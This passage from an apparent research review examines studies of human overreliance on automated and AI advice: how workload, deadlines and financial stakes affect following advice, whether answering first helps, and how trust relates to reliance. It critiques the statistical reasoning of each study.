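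Each extra ship added about 0.06 to the log-odds of switching on the aid, and each one-point drop in self-confidence added about 0.45. Going from 2 to 15 ships would raise use of the aid from 45% to about 64% if self-confidence stayed the same. The fall in self-confidence would raise it further, to about 73%, close to the 78% Patton observed.

The number of ships is known exactly, whereas a workload rating on a five-point scale is a rough measure of what someone felt. The number of ships may partly be a proxy for feelings that the ratings did not capture, so the results don't show that only the actual difficulty of a task matters, and not how difficult it feels.

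Patton tried to separate the two by changing how hard 15 ships seemed, expecting them to seem difficult to people who had just seen 2 ships and easy to people who had just seen 28. But the groups rated 15 ships about equally hard (3.97 and 4.15) and did not differ significantly in their use of the aid. Patton describes an older experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010) in which telling people that a trial would be difficult, whatever its real difficulty, made them agree with an automated system more often. Schwark and colleagues did not ask whether people then found the trial difficult, so expecting a hard task may have been enough to increase agreement.

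In the ship task, people who switched on the aid when they were struggling generally did better as a result. As in the truck experiment, using the aid did not mean accepting its mistakes. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues is better evidence that difficulty can increase overreliance, because the researchers counted wrong suggestions separately.

### Why a high workload can go with low trust

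In studies that ask people to rate their workload instead of varying it, those who report a higher workload tend to trust automation less. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb sites and enemy territory favoured one route, while an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Each student chose once, then rated their workload, the risk, and their trust in the map and the officer.

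Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. After controlling for dispositional trust, trust was 0.23 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of workload (β = −0.23). Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant. According to the discussion section, reliance did not differ significantly with workload either, although the results section gives no figures for this. If that is right, workload was related to students' trust but not to their choices. However, each student made only one choice, which is a crude measure of reliance and could easily have missed a small effect.

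*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn) reports almost the same relation (β = −0.25) after also controlling for perceived risk. This appears to be a second analysis of the same students, not a replication. Both papers report an average of 67.4, but one gives it as trust in the officer and the other as workload.

The workload scale was also unreliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.49. The researchers suggest that a question about physical demand made little sense to people clicking a mouse. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true relation could be stronger, but a scale whose items correlate so weakly may not measure workload at all.

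Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people have too little capacity left to judge whether automation deserves their trust. It is just as plausible that distrust raised reported workload, since a student who distrusted the map may have worked harder to compare it with the officer's account. Everyone faced the same decision and rated their workload afterwards, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

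Higher workload also went with lower trust in an assistant that ran on a language model. Rejc (2026), in *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, analysed a study in which 36 people operated a laboratory machine for mixing coloured water while wearing a headset that displayed instructions over their view of the machine. Half had only a manual, and the other half could also ask the assistant, which used an OpenAI model. Among those with the assistant, the correlations between workload and trust after each of three tasks were −0.59, −0.59 and −0.71.

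The correlations were weaker in the group with only the manual (−0.33, −0.38 and −0.57), and Rejc concludes that the assistant strengthened the link between trust and workload. With 18 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The study can't show the effect of complexity either, because everyone did the tasks in the same order, from simplest to most complex. They followed a recipe, then found a faulty pump, then corrected a machine that someone had set up wrongly. People with the assistant reported the lowest workload on the last and supposedly hardest task, apparently because practice outweighed the added complexity. Their average trust hardly changed across the tasks, staying between 3.51 and 3.56 out of 5.

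### Following a language model's wrong instructions

Rejc then ran a second study with 18 new participants and the same machine and headset, but in the first task the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. The relevant page of the manual, which was still correct, appeared beside the assistant's reply, so participants could catch the errors by comparing the two. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one measured overreliance directly. On average, participants followed 39% of the wrong instructions, and 11 of the 18 followed at least one.

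The errors could also explain the link between workload and trust. After the first task, trust averaged 2.63, compared with 3.51 for participants in the earlier study who received accurate guidance. Reported workload was above 8 on a scale of 1 to 20, compared with about 4.5. Bad advice can both make a task harder and make the adviser seem less trustworthy, so the two ratings would be related even if neither affected the other. Some of the gap is probably due to differences between the two groups, since workload was also higher in the second study's later tasks, where the assistant made no mistakes.

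The 11 people who followed wrong instructions reported about the same workload on that task as the 7 who didn't (8.48 versus 8.12). Rejc takes this as a sign that overreliance comes mainly from differences in trust and critical engagement, not from mental demand. But similar ratings don't rule out workload as a cause, because people who skip checks have less to do and may report a lower workload. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the workload directly, for example by giving half of the participants a second task.

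Trust seems to be a better explanation at first sight. People who reported more trust after the task had followed more of the wrong instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The ratings from before the task make this less convincing:

| Group | Trust before the first task (1–5) | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong instruction | 3.14 | 2.92 |
| Followed none | 2.98 | 2.17 |

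The groups started with similar levels of trust, and most of the difference developed during the task. The people who avoided the errors presumably noticed some of them and came to trust the assistant less, while those who missed them had less reason to change their minds. Much of the correlation may therefore exist because catching errors lowers trust, rather than because trust makes people miss errors. The initial ratings were not very reliable (alpha was 0.57), so they could have hidden a real difference. But they give little support to the claim that people overrelied because they trusted the assistant more from the start.

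The headset also recorded where people looked. People who trusted the assistant more spent more time looking at its replies and less at the manual, which Rejc interprets as less checking. These correlations combine three measurements from each of the 18 people as if they came from 54 different people, which makes them look more certain than they are.

Looking at the manual did not clearly protect people from overreliance. In the first task, people who followed wrong instructions looked at it for an average of 333 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for those who followed none. The difference was not significant, but if overreliance came from ignoring the manual, one would expect the first group to have looked at it for less time. Some people may have looked at the right page without noticing that it contradicted the assistant. Others may have noticed and followed the assistant anyway, which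 Rejc also counted as overreliance.

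## Experiments on time pressure

A deadline leaves people less time to check an AI's advice, which should make them follow it more. But it also leaves them less time to read the advice and reconsider their own answer, which should make them follow it less. Which effect is larger probably depends on when the advice appears. For example, a clerk might have 30 seconds for a form that would take her a minute to complete alone. If the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, she can copy it and finish on time. If she has to enter her own answer first, she spends the 30 seconds on a guess, and keeping it is quicker than reading the advice and reconsidering. She can therefore follow the advice more in the first case without trusting the AI more.

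### Advice before or after the user's answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested both orders. Online participants played doctors choosing a medicine for each sick alien. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, so anyone with enough time could work out the answer or check the AI's. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one that would also work in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%.

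Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with advice shown immediately, advice shown after a first answer, and no advice. A fourth group had no AI. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with no timers and others with two. One timer counted down the session and the other allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, though people could go over that limit.

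| Group | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first (p = 0.008) and by 8 when people answered first. The 10-point difference between these increases has a standard error of about 9, so it could be chance, though it is consistent with hurried people copying whatever is already on the screen. There is better evidence that order matters under time pressure, since among people with timers, those who saw the advice first overrelied more than those who answered first (p = 0.04).

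Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. This includes mistakes people would have made without the AI, and the group with no AI made many more mistakes when timed. Second-best medicines earned half marks, which helps explain why accuracy fell by only 3 points while overreliance rose by 18.

Participants could also treat more aliens by following the AI quickly. At the average speeds and accuracies in the table, someone who saw the advice first would score about 12 points in 20 minutes without timers and 22 with them, while someone who answered first would score about 17 with timers. The instructions asked participants to be accurate but also to treat as many patients as possible, so the group that overrelied most on the AI arguably did the job best.

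In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, there was only a small and non-significant rise when advice came first, from 51% to 56%. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed, which probably hid part of the effect. If this happens at work, a busy week could change how people use an AI in the quieter week that follows, although five-minute blocks are weak evidence for that.

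### Whether the same people keep overrelying

Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. In both experiments, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half. This held in the main experiment with and without timers. In the earlier one, behaviour in the first block predicted behaviour in the rest of the session only if that block had timers.

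The researchers take this as evidence of an underlying trait, but the trait may not be a tendency to trust AI. People who are bad at logic puzzles would also match the AI's wrong answers more often throughout, because the measure includes mistakes they made on their own. Neither the Big Five personality traits nor need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard) significantly predicted who overrelied. Twenty minutes on one task is also a short time to establish a trait.

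### Time to look and time to decide

People who answer before seeing AI advice need time to study the problem and time to reconsider their answer once the advice appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two periods separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time they had to study the problem first depended on the task. A short deadline can therefore make people less likely to follow the AI, provided that it falls after the advice appears and they already have an answer to return to.

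Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues with the opposite result. Participants started from the AI's prediction, and more time helped them to move away from it and use their own knowledge. The two findings are compatible if people in a hurry stay with their first answer, whether it is their own or the AI's.

Experiments on luggage screening complicate this explanation. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of bags. The shorter time harmed the performance of people who had no aid and of those who received an automated aid's advice before the inspection, but not of those who received it afterwards. Late advice evidently helped people who had inspected the image in a hurry. However, the time limit applied to the inspection, so they may have had enough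 time to take in the advice, unlike people who have to rush their final decision.

In most conditions, people with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone. They would have done better if they had followed it more often, at least with the highly reliable version. Similarly, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that time pressure made people depend more on an aid in a simulated drone search for targets, and that this improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable.

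Neither result shows why people depended on the aid. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later study by Rieger and Manzey, hints at reduced checking. People searched less of a simulated medical image when they were short of time, and also when they had an aid. Using automation more often is different from checking less. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning missile strikes used automation more often under time pressure without significantly changing their strategy for solving the problem.

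### Experts with ten seconds per image

Most of the participants in these experiments were not experts, but for *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 people who worked in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then saw the images again two weeks later with estimates from an AI. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred before it ended, but participants could still enter an estimate afterwards.

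The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the second estimate equals the first, to 1, where it equals the AI's. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, over 280 estimates each. The difference was statistically significant in a test for an increase only (p = 0.005). A reanalysis in *Stuck on Suggestions*, with slightly different averages of 0.48 and 0.54, also found it significant in a test for a change in either direction (p = 0.017).

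It is less certain that the whole increase reflects reliance. The formula is

reliance = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|second estimate − AI's estimate| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

The measure doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so someone who moves away from the advice still gets a positive score. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and then says 35% scores 0.17, while the usual weight of advice would be −0.25. People rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, and hurried estimates probably vary more, so the countdown could raise the score even if nobody gave the AI more attention.

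The countdown increased reliance on the AI but did not clearly increase overreliance. The reanalysis counted cases in which an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that this difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Across all images, the AI reduced the experts' errors, and with its help the countdown made little difference to accuracy (the average error was 12.2 points with the countdown and 11.7 without it).

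Rosbach and colleagues focused mainly on cases where the AI made the same mistake as the expert, meaning that both were wrong in the same direction and their estimates were within 15 points of each other. In these cases, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI shared their mistake (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24). The weights are hard to separate when the two estimates are nearly the same, but the rise in confidence is a concern in itself because it may discourage checking.

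The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this false confirmation and concluded that it weakened it. Their evidence is a coefficient relating the distance between the final estimate and the AI's to the distance at the start, which fell from 0.65 to 0.56. But this could just be the increase in reliance again. If an expert gives the AI a fixed weight *w*, then

remaining distance from the AI = (1 − *w*) × original distance

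A rise in *w* from 0.35 to 0.44 would produce a fall from 0.65 to 0.56 whether or not the AI had confirmed the expert's view. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to compare the weights for confirming and contradicting advice, with and without the countdown.

### Pressure from money

People working under a time limit often also have something to lose. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared these two kinds of pressure by asking 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people are barely better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and answered again. The AI was right about half of the 24 reviews.

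Everyone earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and for another third they earned the money only if they answered within 30 seconds. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third group also read explanations by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why a review was genuine or fake, whichever the AI had answered, so its explanations supported the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

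In the group that saw ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit made people less likely to correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and less likely to keep a right first answer after wrong advice. Both effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028 and 0.009). In the other two groups, the time limit had no significant effect on either measure.

The time limit seems to have made participants worse at telling good advice from bad, since they accepted more of the AI's wrong advice and less of its right advice. They took about 20 seconds per review, so they rushed even though they had time left. Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed participants relied more on the AI, and one participant did write of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But if people in general had just followed the AI more, they would also have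 accepted more of its right advice. The measures are rough because each person saw only four pieces of right advice and four of wrong advice under each kind of pressure, and only some of those contradicted the person's first answer.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but it also made those who read ChatGPT's explanations less likely to reject wrong advice (p = 0.016 after correction). As with the speed-dating predictions, more effort can't help much if the material doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge the advice.

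Two newer studies also suggest that higher stakes don't have one consistent effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deferred to wrong advice more often, although this was only a trend. People who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers, and were more willing to admit that they didn't know. In a follow-up, 853 people could not choose whether to see the advice. Financial incentives improved their accuracy only when advice was present, according to the reported interaction, but one sentence in the results reports the reverse.

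### Trust under a deadline

To test whether a deadline raises reliance by raising trust, researchers would need trust ratings from people with and without the deadline. Swaroop and colleagues describe overreliance as related to trust, but they didn't test this link because they asked participants how helpful the AI was, not how much they trusted it. Rosbach and colleagues asked experts only how confident they were in each estimate. Confidence was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, so a loss of confidence is unlikely to explain the higher reliance. However, the experts gave these ratings after seeing the advice, and people can feel sure of an answer because the AI supplied it.

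Haduong and Smith measured trust in the adviser with four questions, but only once, after all the reviews, so their data can't show whether trust rose in the timed part. People who reported more trust accepted correct advice less often and rejected wrong advice more often, the opposite of what one would expect. Coding the answers in reverse would produce this pattern, although the paper gives no sign that this happened.

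The experiments therefore don't establish whether trust plays a part. A direct effect is plausible, because time pressure can increase reliance within minutes even when the AI's accuracy hasn't changed. But people may also come to trust an AI more when they need its help, and none of these trust or confidence ratings would have detected that.

### Deadlines with current AI tools

The advisers in these experiments were much simpler than the AI most people now use. The advice in the alien puzzles was simulated, and the pathologists used a small image detector. A basic text classifier judged the hotel reviews, and ChatGPT added the explanations in January 2025. Each adviser gave one answer to one question. Someone with a deadline can now hand a whole task to a language model, and may never form their own answer to compare with the AI's.

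*Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this situation, run to validate a new measure of reliance. Forty people built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers considered it well established that time pressure increases reliance on tools, citing the alien, pathology and hotel experiments among others, so they expected the one-hour group to score higher if the measure was valid.

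That design is reasonable for testing a measure of reliance, but it tests the effect of deadlines poorly because it assumes that time pressure increases reliance. If the scores were no higher in the one-hour group, either the measure or the assumption could be wrong. The assumption also has weaker support than the citations suggest, since participants in the hotel experiment accepted correct advice less often under time pressure. Higher reliance would not show overreliance unless someone also checked how many of the AI's mistakes ended up in the applications.

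### Answering first as a remedy

People seem to hold on to their first answer, so making them give one before they see the advice might reduce overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues report that it did in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which had no time pressure. In the timed alien puzzles, overreliance was 44% when people answered first, compared with 59% when they didn't, but each puzzle took 14 seconds longer and accuracy was hardly any higher.

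The benefit of answering first may be concentrated among people who overrely on advice. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed arrangements, these people's accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 55% when advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. An AI system could in principle track how each person uses its advice and prompt only some users to answer first on hard cases. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, instead concludes from the same research that showing advice first may be the better compromise between accuracy and time for people who need to be quick.

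Answering first can also make people reject advice they should accept. Swaroop and colleagues raise the concern that experts who have already put effort into a diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI's. They cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), which compared the two orders for X-ray diagnoses.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of delaying advice, without a deadline. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and did so in 27% of cases. They followed advice they had asked for more often than advice that appeared automatically, and made more mistakes when they didn't ask and the AI would have been right. Overall, they did no better than with automatic advice.

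In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The paper concludes that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. People did reject 41% of the right advice they saw in this arrangement, compared with about 6% when the advice appeared alongside the photographs. But the comparison is unfair, because they saw the advice only in cases where they already disagreed with it. Counting all decisions gives a different picture:

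| Outcome per 1,000 decisions | Advice shown with photographs | Answer first, advice only if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Went against a right AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Followed a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer | – | 19 |
| Total mistakes | 77 | 68 |

When people answered first, they rejected fewer of the AI's right answers and followed fewer than half as many of its wrong answers after seeing them. But people often made the same mistakes as the AI on their own, and since the AI agreed with them, nothing prompted them to look again. With these cases included, people who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer 28 times per 1,000 decisions, compared with 21 when they saw all the advice. Total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

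When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer in 84% of cases. Asking for a first answer therefore works best when people and the AI make different mistakes. Where they tend to make the same ones, as the pathologists and the AI sometimes did, a first answer offers little protection, and seeing that the AI agrees could make people more confident in the error. Under a deadline, a first answer given in a few seconds may be little better than a guess, and a person with no time to reconsider may keep it even when the AI is right.

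## Studies that measure trust and following in the same people

Trust can explain why busy people follow AI advice only if being busy raises their trust and higher trust makes them follow more advice. The workload experiments gave little support for the first step, since trust mostly stayed the same or fell. The second step is easier to study because researchers can measure trust and following in the same people and check whether the two are correlated.

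### The average correlation

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that correlate people's trust in automation with how much they depend on it. The average correlation was low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, lists 25 correlations averaging .15. At that average, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much people depend on automation (0.15² ≈ 0.02).

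A correlation of .15 can matter in practice, even though it explains only about two per cent of the variance. Suppose that half of an AI's users trust it, and that half of all users follow a particular piece of advice. With a correlation of .15, 57.5% of those who trust the AI follow the advice, compared with 42.5% of the others. This difference is noticeable but far too small to justify using people's behaviour as a measure of their trust.

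The correlations range from −.23 to .71, and the extremes come from very small samples. The .71 comes from an experiment with six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.24 to .97. But chance doesn't explain all of the variation, since the correlations still range from −.22 to .45 among samples of at least 50 people. The average therefore mixes situations where trust matters with others where it hardly does, and may not describe any of them well.

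The studies also measured different things. Some counted how often people acted on an alarm, some how often they took its silence to mean all was well, and some how often they switched the automation on. Researchers used different trust questionnaires and gave them at different points in the experiment. Five of the 25 correlations come from one paper by Chien and colleagues and appear to describe the same 360 people. Another paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, and Patton notes that this omission may distort the average slightly.

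An average of such varied studies is good evidence that trust and reliance differ, but it can't show how much more advice people would follow if their trust rose. It is also weak evidence about overreliance, because the measures generally count following right advice and following wrong advice together.

### Trust and checking

Trust seems to be more closely related to monitoring. The dissertation gives an average correlation of −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look less at it or at the data behind it. However, this averages three correlations from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

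Patton left out an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people could reveal extra information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. People who trusted the automation more revealed the information more often (r = .35), and including this result weakens the average correlation to −.14. Patton's reason was that opening and understanding new information takes more effort than glancing at a display. But people who check an AI's advice often have to open a source and read it, so this experiment is arguably the most relevant of the three.

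A larger study of AI advice supports the negative relationship. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

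People who reported more trust at the end had used the AI's verdict more often (r = .43) and said less often that they had based their decisions on the documents (r = −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But reading the documents carefully could also have lowered trust by giving people more chances to notice the AI's errors. Almost everyone opened at least some of the documents, so the result is mainly about how much people said they had used them.

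The study also reports a negative correlation between trust and following within each of its three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−.35, −.17 and −.35). This is puzzling because the overall correlation is positive. That could happen only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and following, and they did not. The three figures average −.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents, so the paper may have mislabelled the correlations for document use as correlations for following.

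*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that analyses the same experiment, repeats these figures but calls the trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". The new name makes a weakness in the .43 figure easier to see. The questionnaire asks about intentions as well as beliefs, and people who have just relied on an AI will often say they are willing to rely on it.

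### Differences between people and changes within a person

A correlation between people may reveal little about what happens when one person's trust changes. Suppose two clerks, Ana and Ben, use the same AI. Ben gives high ratings to most things, so he rates his trust at 8 out of 10 when the AI is doing well and 6 after it has made mistakes. Ana rates hers at 5 and 3. Both follow 60% of the AI's advice in the good periods and 40% in the bad ones. Each clerk follows more advice when trusting the AI more, but a researcher who compared the clerks with each other would find no relationship, because Ben's average trust is three points higher than Ana's and they follow the same amount of advice.

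Trust and following could also be strongly correlated between clerks even if raising any one clerk's trust would not change whether that clerk follows the AI. For example, clerks who know little about tax might both trust the AI more and follow it more because they have no answer of their own.

Situational trust changes within a person. The claim is that the same clerk trusts the AI more on a busy day and follows more advice as a result. A correlation between trust and following across people, whether high or low, can't show whether this is true. To test the claim, researchers need to measure each person's trust and following several times.

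*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured both trust and following over sequences of 30 problems. Some participants answered school science questions with two options, while doctors chose one of four diagnoses for each patient description. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with what the participant did on the next problem.

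Participants with higher trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer on the next problem when they disagreed with it. The correlations were between .80 and .95 in the three versions of the experiment. Higher trust also correlated with more overreliance (.50 to .78) and less underreliance (−.74 to −.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

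These correlations are much higher than those in other studies, partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They grouped the decisions by trust rating, worked out the switch rate in each group, and correlated the ratings with those rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The correlation between the ratings and the average switch rates is 1, but the correlation between the ratings and individual decisions is only about .25.

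The groups also combined decisions from different people. A participant who always rated trust at 9 and always switched would strengthen the correlation, even though neither their trust nor their behavior changed. The results therefore mix differences between people with changes within each person. Subtracting each person's average trust from their ratings would help separate the two.

The order of events is a strength. Participants rated their trust before they saw the next piece of advice, so they could not have raised the rating to justify following it. But trust may not have caused the switching. Someone who got an answer wrong when the AI got it right has reason to trust the AI more and to doubt herself more, and the doubt alone could make her switch next time. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which AI users often don't, so their trust probably changed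 more than it would at work.

In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason intervened only when a participant's trust was high. In some, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. In another, making participants wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance. They learned nothing new about the AI during the wait, so people with high trust probably overrelied partly because they decided too quickly. This is consistent with both accounts, because high trust and a lack of time could each reduce the same kind of thinking. The experiments did not vary trust, so they do not show how much overreliance it caused.

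### When trust changes but following does not

In the experiments that Patton reviewed, trust and following both generally rose as the AI became more reliable, while the results for workload were mixed. Patton and Wickens found that trust rose twice as fast as following. For example, an improvement that raised trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale might raise following by only 10 percentage points. Trust ratings and rates of following are hard to put on a common scale, so this ratio is only approximate. But if following is less sensitive than trust, a warning that makes people trust an AI less may do little to stop them from following it.

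Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reached a similar conclusion from a review of six studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, exposed people to AI errors and measured their behaviour afterwards. According to the review, trust fell modestly and reliance fell even less. In another study, higher risk affected stated trust more than reliance. The remaining four did not measure reliance in this way, so the conclusion depends on very few experiments.

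How often people follow advice can also change when their trust does not. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Half of the participants saw the advice immediately, and half gave their own answer first. Some in each half also saw which facts about the student supported the AI's prediction. Participants learned which answers were right only after completing a trust questionnaire at the end.

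Trust had a correlation of .25 with how often people agreed with the AI. This may be because people trust an AI that tends to give the answers they would have given anyway. But among those who answered before seeing the AI's advice, trust also had a correlation of .25 with the switch rate, which covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. This suggests that shared opinions do not explain the whole relationship.

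People who answered first followed more wrong advice, although their trust was no higher overall. The estimated effect was 0.46 in log-odds, enough to raise overreliance from 40% to about 51%. Explanations were associated with higher trust among people who answered first (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.20 without explanations) and lower trust among the others (3.09 compared with 3.25), but had no detectable effect on overreliance. So neither trust nor overreliance clearly changed when the other did.

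The finding about answering first contradicts the result from the timed alien puzzles, where answering first reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into an answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. The result may instead reflect something peculiar about the four students the AI got wrong, since everyone saw the same four. The study's measure of overreliance also included mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

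People who said they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less but did not rely on it less, perhaps because they had no better answer of their own. In the interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was available at any hour and they could make mistakes in private. Convenience is another plausible reason to use a source that one doesn't fully trust, though interviews can't show how common this is.

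### Trust as a mediator

To test whether trust mediates the effect of something in the situation, researchers usually multiply two estimates:

effect through trust = effect of the situation on trust × effect of trust on following

Patton cites three papers, two by Chancey and colleagues and one by Hussein and colleagues, which found that trust mediates the effect of reliability on dependence, meaning that reliability affects dependence at least partly by changing trust. For example, suppose an improvement in reliability raises trust by 2 points, and each point of trust raises following by 4 percentage points. The improvement then raises following by 8 percentage points through trust. If following rises by 12 percentage points in total, the other 4 come from something other than trust.

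None of this shows that trust mediates the effect of workload. Reliability is a fact about the AI, so it naturally affects what people expect from it, but a ringing telephone or a shorter deadline gives no information about how good the AI is. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of workload on trust separately. A heavier workload could even lower trust, in which case its effect through trust would be to reduce following. The effect of trust on following may carry over from these studies, but it could also differ when people are busy.

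The second number is uncertain even for reliability. Experimenters can randomly assign people to a more reliable AI, but they only observe participants' trust. A more reliable AI may also make people doubt their own ability. If self-confidence falls as trust rises, an analysis that includes only trust will mistake some of the effect of self-doubt for an effect of trust. Trust questionnaires that include questions about reliability also make it hard to separate trust from the belief that the AI is usually right.

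*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a language model and found no mediation. In the experiment, 407 people decided whether to approve money that experts had recommended for the risks of a fictional flood barrier. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not tailor its explanations to the person's work and hobbies. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the money rejected it after the conversation.

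People who thought the assistant was more competent were more likely to reject the money in their final decision, after controlling for their first decision (β = .21). But neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on trust or on the decision, so trust had no effect to mediate. Yazan and colleagues point out that they measured trust after the decision, so the link between trust and rejection does not show that trust caused the rejection. Because the decision had no right answer, the experiment measured conformity to advice, not overreliance.

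### Measures of situational trust

Few of these studies measured situational trust separately. Hergeth and colleagues did so in 2016, in a study of 35 people and an automated driving system. According to Patton's table, people with higher situational trust tended to monitor the automation less (r = −.27), but the correlation for dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust, was almost the same (−.25). If each person contributed one value to these correlations, the true correlation for situational trust could plausibly be anywhere from −.55 to .07. The study therefore gives no reason to think that situational trust matters more than dispositional trust.

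The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving would allow more such studies, but it fits AI advice poorly. A driver relies on an automated car by letting it drive and perhaps looking away, whereas someone given AI advice decides whether to accept a particular answer.

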